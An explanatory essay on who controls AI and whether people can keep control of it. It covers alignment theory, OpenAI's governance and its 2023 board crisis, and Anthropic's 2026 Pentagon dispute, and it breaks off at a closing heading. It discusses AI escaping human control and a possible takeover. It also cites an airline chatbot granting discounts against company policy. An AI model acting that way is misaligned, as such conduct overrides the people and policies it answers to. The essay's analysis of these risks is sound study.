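# Who Controls AI, Who Benefits and Who Pays: The Two-Fold Control Problem

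## The two questions of control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for tasks that otherwise take human judgement, such as reading, writing, planning or recognising what a picture shows. Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. A computer adjusts these parameters step by step as it processes training data. Training and running a model require compute, meaning chips and time on them, and the largest models need so much that few organisations can afford to build one. An AI agent is a system, usually containing a model, that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. It might search a company's files, write a program, run it and email the result, with occasional human checks or none.

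Every powerful technology raises the question of which people control it, and advanced AI also raises the question of whether people as a whole will keep control over it. "Two-fold control problem" is a convenient name for these two questions, though the phrase has no established single source and philosophers usually discuss the questions separately. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, "control problem" refers only to how humans could control a superintelligent system, one far more capable than they are. The entry covers concentrated wealth, and the environmental damage that some firms seem to leave society to bear, in separate discussions of politics, economics and the natural environment.

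The two questions are worth keeping apart because their answers can differ. A gang of fraudsters with a flawless tool for imitating voices has no control problem in the encyclopedia's sense, since the tool does exactly what its owners want, but everyone else suffers for it. Conversely, a system owned by a public body that answered to voters could still escape everyone's control. If engineers found a way to make every AI system follow its operator's wishes exactly, it would matter even more who the operators were. And even if a law gave every citizen an equal share in every AI company, nobody would be any closer to knowing how to make a system do what its owners want.

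In practice the two questions interact, and an answer to one can make the other harder. If a government lets only a handful of trusted organisations run a dangerous model, fewer people could lose control of it, but those few have more power over everyone else.

### Wiener and Hawking

Both questions are older than the term "artificial intelligence". In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed a book on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) in the newspaper *Le Monde*. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that would gather data on production, markets and average human psychology, forecast a population's likely behavior, and so make the state the best-informed player in every game. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote the book, replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that there was no need to fear such a machine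 taking control of humanity on its own, because it was "far too crude and imperfect". The danger he saw was that machines, though "helpless by themselves", might be used by one person, or one block of people, "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) dates the warning to 1950, and it appears in almost the same words in the revised text of 1954.

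That is almost entirely the question of who controls the machine. Wiener set the other question aside because of the limits of the machines of his time, and he was careful to write that their weakness protects people only "so far". He also warned in the same chapter that a machine able to learn would not be obliged to make the decisions people would have made, or would accept.

Ten years later, the emphasis had moved to whether makers could control their machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reported that programs for playing checkers could beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of training, and concluded that they had escaped their makers' fully effective control. His argument depended more on speed and information than on intelligence. People control a process by watching what happens and adjusting. If a machine works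 faster than anyone can follow, a person may be able to switch it off but not know when to do so. His example, which involves no malice or even cleverness, was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

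The best-known statement of the two questions together is in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), which says that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". People tend to credit the statement to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose name The Independent put in its headline, but he signed the article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A reprint dates the article to 1 May 2014, but the text was circulating by 22 April, when Wei quoted the sentence in the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*.

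The sentence is memorable, but its weakest part is the division into short term and long term, which suggests that the first question stops mattering when the second begins. The article, a brief newspaper piece prompted by a Hollywood film, offers no argument for this, and it is hard to see what the argument would be. If people can control very advanced AI, it will still matter in the long term which people control it. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of a small loss of control with 1960 technology, so the second question is not only a long-term one.

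### Aligned with whom?

Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the right goals. Definitions in the field are often vague about whose goals these are, referring to what "we" want without identifying the "we". *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) addresses this by treating the use of AI as a case of delegation, like hiring an employee. In economic terms, a principal hands a task to an agent, which can be a human or a machine. The principal gains because the agent is faster, better informed or has more time. The agent needs some discretion to use those advantages, but the same discretion allows things to go wrong.

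Delegation to an AI system has three steps. The principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into suitable actions. Korinek and Balwit give an example of failure at each step. Mark specifies too narrow a goal. He builds a recommendation model to maximise the time users spend engaged with a social network, and to his dismay it also increases political polarisation. Tim fails to convey his goal. At 11 p.m. he tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother, but his brother is in the contact list as Jonathan and the phone calls his boss. Ted's goal is implemented badly. He wants a program for screening job applications that is free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the program uses names, addresses and schools as substitutes.

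All three are failures of direct alignment, which means that a system does what the person or organisation operating it wants. In a second version of Mark's story, the model and the polarisation are the same, but he learns of the polarisation and carries on. This is a success of direct alignment but a failure of social alignment, which means that a system's effects are acceptable to everyone it affects, not only its operator. (The example assumes that the model polarises its users. Whether recommendation models do so is an empirical question.) The two cases differ in what the operator wants, so inspecting the software could not distinguish them.

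Whether the operator's interests match everyone else's depends on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision that caused them. Externalities can be positive. For example, a tool that speeds up scientific discovery may be worth far more to the world than its developer earns from it. Negative externalities include lost privacy, unfair rejections by a screening program, and lower wages where software displaces workers.

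A hypothetical example shows how a system can have one kind of alignment without the other. A company runs a system that earns it 10 and costs other people 15. The company is content because the system does what it was meant to do, but society as a whole is worse off by 5. A milder version would earn the company 7 and cost others 2, leaving society better off by 5. Left alone, the company picks the first version because it earns more. If a law made the company compensate the people it harms in full, the first version would lose it 5 and the milder version would earn it 5, so it would pick the milder one.

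| | Company | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, no rule | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Milder version, no rule | +7 | −2 | +5 |
| First version, company pays for harm | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Milder version, company pays for harm | +5 | 0 | +5 |

With the rule in force, the company chooses the milder version out of self-interest. Some harm remains, which is acceptable under this approach. Korinek and Balwit point out that the general aim is to take externalities properly into account, which need not mean reducing them to zero.

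Better engineering would not have produced this result. Improving direct alignment makes the system better at earning money for the company, and might turn 10 and 15 into 12 and 18. Engineers may well be needed to invent the milder version, but they cannot give the company a reason to choose it. That reason has to come from a rule, from pressure by employees, customers or shareholders, from a bargain, or from the operator's own conscience. Conscience is the least dependable of these, partly because people are selfish and partly because even an altruist can misjudge what others want. In Korinek and Balwit's analysis, an altruist who does so becomes a dictator if nobody can correct them.

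In bargaining, much depends on who starts with which rights. If the company is free to do as it likes, the people it harms could pay it to switch versions. The switch costs the company 3 and saves them 13, so any payment in between leaves both sides better off. The harmed end up somewhere between −5 and −15, and the company somewhere between +10 and +20. If the people affected instead have the right to charge for the harm, the outcome is the last row of the table. The same system runs either way, but different people pay. In reality, the harmed may number millions, disagree among themselves, or not know that the system exists. Often nobody has measured the harm, which is 15 in this example. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose impact assessments for AI projects with broad social effects, much like the environmental assessments for motorways and airports.

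This calculation has two difficulties. First, adding 10 to −15 assumes that a unit of gain or loss counts the same whoever receives it. If the system had earned 20, the total would be positive, but the neighbours would still lose 15. Someone who judges a society by its total output would approve, while someone who judges it by the condition of its worst-off members might not. Second, "what society wants" may not exist. Suppose one voter prefers policy A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Condorcet noticed this problem in 1785, and in 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual preferences, short of letting one person dictate, avoids this kind of problem in general.

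Korinek and Balwit use a weaker standard: a system is socially misaligned when it goes against the comparisons most people agree on, even if they cannot agree on a full ranking. This standard is workable, but it covers less as the group grows. A firm's staff may agree on many comparisons, a country on fewer, and humanity on only a few, including that human extinction should be avoided. Social alignment therefore gives the least guidance at the scale where the most powerful systems would have their effects, and rules there have to be made politically.

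Laws traditionally bind the operator of a machine, who must then make sure the machine complies. Korinek and Balwit think that society should increasingly impose norms on AI systems directly, which qualifies the contrast between engineering and rules. Their reason is that an operator may be unscrupulous, or may mean well but fail at direct alignment. Imposing norms directly sometimes makes enforcement easier than before. For example, testing one lending algorithm for bias is simpler than working out how many individual loan officers made their decisions.

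### What it takes to be in control

The language of alignment describes what a system does and for whom, but it is less useful for explaining what people would lose if they "lost control". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that much of the literature on the subject never defines control. They define being in control as being able to choose attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to reach them reliably. This excludes travelling faster than light, which is not attainable; a lottery win, which achieves a goal but not reliably; and the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does.

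The definition is about whether people achieve their goals, not about control over a machine. Chin and colleagues think achieving those goals requires four things, which a court of law can illustrate.

The first requirement is goal-setting, which means someone must be able to decide what the court is for and revise that decision when a goal proves unattainable or undesirable. A legislature that can no longer agree on anything, or repeal an old rule, has lost some control even if every court runs smoothly.

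Control also requires a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. The court hears evidence, reaches a judgement and issues an order, and somebody checks whether the order worked. Wiener's factory owner could have stopped the machines at any moment, but he lacked the sensing part of the loop.

To keep control, a functioning loop also needs enough capacity to handle the disturbances it faces. Chin and colleagues call this capacity requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and explain it with a thermostat. A heating system cannot keep a room warm if it is too weak for a blizzard, however good its thermometer, or if it is powerful but takes the temperature only once a year. Only capacity that the system will actually use counts, so a strong boiler that its owner has set never to exceed half power counts as a weak one. For a court, the equivalent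 of the blizzard could be a large volume of fabricated evidence.

Finally, the parts of a system need compatible goals. Courts rely on clerks, expert witnesses and software suppliers, who all have their own aims. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company, which cannot directly control how its drivers drive, so it sets routes and bonuses that give them a reason to arrive on time. If a subsystem's goals diverge from those of the whole, or two subsystems work against each other, the people at the top may keep issuing instructions without getting results.

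People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. If AI-generated fakes swamp the courts, for example, the courts lose some of their ability to establish facts, but no AI system gains that ability. Control over AI is also separate from control over the things people care about. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that granted discounts against company policy. The airline failed to control its chatbot, but the public's ability to run its own affairs was hardly at stake. Conversely, companies could firmly control every AI system in the world while most people could no longer influence anything important.

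Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that the concept covers both an overworked court and the end of human self-government, which risks blurring the difference between them. They accept that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time and does not need superintelligence. To keep the cases distinct, they ask each time who has lost control, and at what level. A driver who lets software choose the route, for example, still controls the destination. For humanity as a whole, "loss of human control" is best kept for a state in which people can no longer set the goals that matter to them and reliably reach them, because of what AI systems do. The arguments that AI could bring this about, whether by a takeover or by slow displacement, need weighing separately.

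Other critics think there is no control to lose. Some social theorists hold that outsiders can only disturb a political system or an economy, not control it, and others have argued that humanity never had control. Chin and colleagues reply to the theorists that shaping the conditions under which others act, as the delivery company does with its bonuses, is an imperfect form of control. This reply seems right, though limited, and it also helps answer the second objection. If control comes in degrees, people who never had full control can still lose the part they had.

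The "who" in this definition also connects the two questions of control. If it refers to a company, a government or a profession, the question is about the distribution of control, meaning how the power to design, direct, restrict or stop an AI system is divided among people and institutions. If it refers to humanity, the question is about loss of human control. A small group using AI to seize power would fall between the two. Humans would still be in control, in the sense that the group could set goals and reach them very reliably, but nearly everyone else would have lost that ability.

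### Five questions to ask of a case

Arguments about AI and power often go wrong because the word "control" covers several roles held by different people. Five questions help separate these roles: who designs the system, who has access to it, who benefits, who pays, and who can correct or stop it.

Designers choose the goal and how to convey it, so they largely control Korinek and Balwit's first two steps. Access determines who can be an operator and on what terms. It may be open to anyone with an internet connection or limited to a few customers the developer has picked. Benefits and costs, the columns of the table above, need separate questions because a positive total can hide a large transfer from one group to another. Costs include not only money but also lost privacy, worse working conditions, and risks that people never agreed to run.

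Both halves of the control problem bear most directly on the question of who can correct or stop a system, and a legal right to intervene is only part of the answer. Intervening takes information about what the system is doing, the authority to change it, and enough time and capacity to act before the damage is done. Different people may well hold these. A regulator may have the authority but learn of the harm a year late, while an engineer inside the company sees it on the first day but has no authority to act. Some systems may have an owner but nobody who has all of these at once.

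## OpenAI: who owns and directs a leading AI company

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, deliberately gives ownership and control to different people. An ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on profits, so whoever holds most of a company's shares usually directs it. OpenAI's founders did not want investors to direct the company, and since 2019 they have kept the right to run it separate from the right to profit from it. OpenAI has reorganised twice, each time to raise more money than its existing structure could attract.

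### The nonprofit and the profit cap

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors must use its assets for a stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because nobody can buy shares in a nonprofit, the founders had to rely on donations, which fell far short of what the computing power it would need would cost.

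In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and staff could hold stakes. The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. The subsidiary capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI said it expected lower multiples for later investors. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. For example, an investor who put in $10 million under the 100-times cap could collect at most $1 billion. If her stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

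Most investors in most companies would never reach a cap on returns of 100 times their investment. OpenAI's founders were thinking of the unusual case in which the first company to build AGI captures a large part of the world's income. In that case, the cap would have worked as a private version of the schemes for sharing AI profits with the public, but it would have done very little in any lesser outcome.

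Microsoft became the main investor. By 2025 it had put in more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. It also supplied the data centres and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence did not extend to AGI, and the nonprofit's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

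On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman, the chief executive, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave the public no examples. The four were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman himself and Brockman, the chair. The four also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

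By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire both men to lead a new AI laboratory, with room for colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

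No court or shareholder vote overruled the directors. They had the legal right to dismiss Altman and could have stood by their decision. But they controlled a legal entity whose value depended on its staff and on chips that Microsoft supplied. If the talks failed, the directors would be left with almost no employees, while the staff would have similar work at Microsoft. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. In the terms Chin and colleagues use for control, the board could decide but lacked the capacity to handle the disturbance its decision caused.

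The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause of Altman's firing was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the company's finances, so the outcome was not simply a victory of profit over safety. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The staff may have been right to revolt, since four people who answered to nobody had made a drastic decision and would not explain it, and a revolt by employees was about the only check on them. If the board had published its evidence, it might have split the staff and won. Still, the nonprofit's board lost in five days, in the clearest test so far of the nonprofit's power over the company.

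### The 2025 conversion

The cap made OpenAI harder to invest in, and in 2024 the company set out to replace it with ordinary shares. Its first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California stood in the way. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. California's, Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charitable assets in that state, conducted his own. Former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers publicly urged both to keep the nonprofit in charge.

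In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's oversight, and completed its conversion that October. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests alongside a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. In Delaware, only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public who think the company has neglected them cannot. The nonprofit matters partly because, as long as it controls the company, a public official has legal standing to ask whether the company is serving its mission.

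Both attorneys general set conditions. The main ones, recorded in a signed memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General, 2025), concern the Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. These shares give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. In the memorandum, "sole" applies only to appointment, so other shareholders might conceivably have some part in removing a director, but they could not choose the successor. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create more Class N shares.

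The company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board but cannot be a member of it.

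The conditions give the attorneys general more information than control. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, a weakening of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so he would have to challenge a change in the Superior Court in San Francisco, which the memorandum designates for disputes. He would still learn of the change in advance, which Microsoft could not count on in 2023.

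### Who gets the money and who appoints the directors

The right to appoint directors does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. When the conversion closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company was then worth about $500 billion. If its value rose by $100 billion and it issued no new shares, the gain would divide like this:

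| Holder | Share | Part of the gain | Directors it can appoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $26 billion | All |
| Microsoft | about 27% | about $27 billion | None |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $47 billion | None |

Holders realize these gains only when they sell shares or the company pays a dividend. The percentages date from October 2025, and each later sale of new shares reduces the percentage held by anyone who does not buy. The last column would stay the same even if the Foundation's stake fell to 5%, as long as it kept its Class N shares. If it gave those up and kept its 26%, it would be a large minority shareholder with no right to choose the board. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own directors decide whether to give up the Class N shares.

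Whether the Foundation gained or lost financially depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that the old system let investors and staff collect at most $1 trillion in total and gave the nonprofit only what was left. If the company eventually made $800 billion for its holders, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old system, compared with $208 billion from a 26% stake. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old system, compared with $1.3 trillion now. The two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount at a total of about $1.35 trillion, the solution to *V* − 1 = 0.26*V*, where *V* is the total in trillions of dollars. The $1 trillion is an invented figure, but the pattern holds for any total cap. The conversion gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is moderately successful and less if it reaches the extreme success for which the cap existed.

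A warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later, makes up part of the difference. The Foundation will get additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price is above that threshold, the more shares it will get. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but doesn't give an amount, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the old arrangement it restores.

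The most obvious weakness in the Foundation's power over the company is that their boards largely overlap. At the conversion, the Foundation's board had eight members, and all of them except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. A second director had to leave the company's board within a year, which still leaves six of the eight on both. Nobody outside elects the Foundation's directors, who fill vacancies themselves. Directors on both boards must take annual training on where their duties lie. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. This has some merit, since a Foundation board that knew little of the business could hardly supervise it. But Altman's critics can reply that seven people are unlikely to dismiss a board on which they sit.

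Microsoft's influence, by contrast, comes from contracts. Under the October 2025 agreement, it keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion. As a shareholder, supplier and licensee on this scale, Microsoft can influence OpenAI without a director on its board.

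Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees and the developer of the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, whereas OpenAI's Foundation grows richer as OpenAI does. The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors through a single share that carries no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Another single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in that company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together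 can overrule the Trust. Before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted that outsiders could not easily judge how secure the trustees' power was because the agreement governing the Trust was not public. Unlike OpenAI's board, the Trust has never openly fought the company's staff and investors.

### Musk's lawsuit and the other critics

Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, withdrew the case and sued again in federal court. He mainly claimed that Altman and Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for private gain. OpenAI answered that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, with himself in charge, and was now using the courts to slow down a rival.

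Emails in the court papers lend some support to both accounts. In September 2017, as the founders discussed creating a for-profit company, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, also on Brockman's behalf, that the proposed structure could leave Musk with absolute control over AGI. In the same email, he questioned why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive. The founders were already arguing about which of them would control the technology, two years before the first investor bought a capped stake.

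In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued, but offered an early trial. A group led by Musk had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which the board turned down. The case went to trial in 2026, and in May a jury rejected the suit, in which Musk sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict against Musk, a donor, does not show that the conversion was good for the public. That judgement belonged to the attorneys general, who had already decided not to object.

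Other critics had no competing business to protect. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The nonprofit's board did try to impose a decision on the company in November 2023, which counts against this claim. But the attempt failed and most of the directors behind it lost their seats, which supports his wider point that the nonprofit has little real control. Directors who remember 2023 have reason to doubt that they could carry out an unpopular decision.

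OpenAI replies that the new structure is "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Its more substantial argument, made before the conversion, was that the nonprofit would hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, making it one of the best-funded philanthropies in the world, and that ordinary shares would let the company raise the capital its mission required. The stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. The claim about raising capital is plausible, because a nonprofit with a claim on everything above a very high cap gains nothing from it if the company runs out of money first. Neither point answers Weissman's objection, though, because a rich foundation can still fail to direct a company it partly owns.

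The safety conditions are a better answer to him, at least in principle. The power to halt a release is narrower than the power to dismiss a chief executive, and using it would probably provoke less resistance. A delayed model loses the staff some money and hurts their pride, but it does not give 700 people a reason to leave. The committee stopping a release that the company badly wanted would be much stronger evidence of control than any clause in the memorandum.

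### The delayed share listing

As of early December 2026, OpenAI was still a private company. On 8 June it announced that it had confidentially submitted registration papers for a share listing but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation at $852 billion. By September the company had turned to another private sale of shares. It valued itself at $1.5 trillion, while investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*).

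OpenAI cut the target for its funding round from $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and it now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had secured about $11 billion by the start of December, according to a Financial Times account cited in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). Anthropic had listed in November, raising more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

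A listing would not by itself change who appoints OpenAI's directors. Public shareholders, like Microsoft and the employees, would have a claim on the company's value but no right to choose its board. Changing that would require the Foundation's consent and three weeks' notice to California. But OpenAI needs tens of billions of dollars, so it has to care what investors think even if they cannot vote. If the Safety and Security Committee halted an important model during a share sale, investors could not overrule it, but they could offer a lower price or decline to buy.

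## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who decides what AI may be used for

Investors and large customers can put pressure on an AI company by withholding money. The US government is a large customer that also has legal powers over its suppliers. In February 2026 it used those powers against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. When Anthropic would not sign one, the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems.

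### The contract and the demand

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of the relationship. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

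Both limits were only written terms in the agreement. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the agreement, Anthropic might well have learned of it from news reports.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, his under secretary Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, continued to exchange drafts by email.

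Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to buy and the second that the military cannot do without it.

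Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from paying for Claude to help with its accounts. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

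OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026). Google and xAI were already supplying models for GenAI.mil. OpenAI's deal lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought, though OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. A technical safeguard could be stronger than a contract clause, because software that OpenAI ran itself could block a forbidden request, which Anthropic had no means of doing. The safeguard's value would depend on what it blocked and who could switch it off.

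### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. One went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who blocked most of the government's measures that month while she considered the case. The other went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government's whole rationale rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked the access to do this. The government also conceded that Claude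 was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of how the company had behaved in the press.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by denying the company a hearing beforehand. She pointed to an email about the contract talks that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation. In it, Michael wrote that "we are very close here". Lin also wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its own AI supplier.

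The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In the majority's view, balancing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's job.

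Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. Under them, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems, but it cannot extend the ban to the rest of the government or to contractors' unrelated business. The rulings conflict on the Constitution, since the appeals court found that Hegseth had not violated it. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

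On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree. Morse bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

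Lin's reasoning is more convincing on the narrow question of sabotage, because a supplier that cannot reach its product cannot switch it off in battle. The government's better argument is about future models, which the Pentagon would have to keep accepting. Its lawyers told Lin that such models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. This is a real problem, but it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI. It justifies singling out Anthropic only if an open disagreement about contract terms is evidence that a company might tamper with its product. That seems backwards, because a company planning sabotage would have signed the contract.

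Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its share listing in November confirmed that it could afford the loss. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts would probably have given in before the deadline.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

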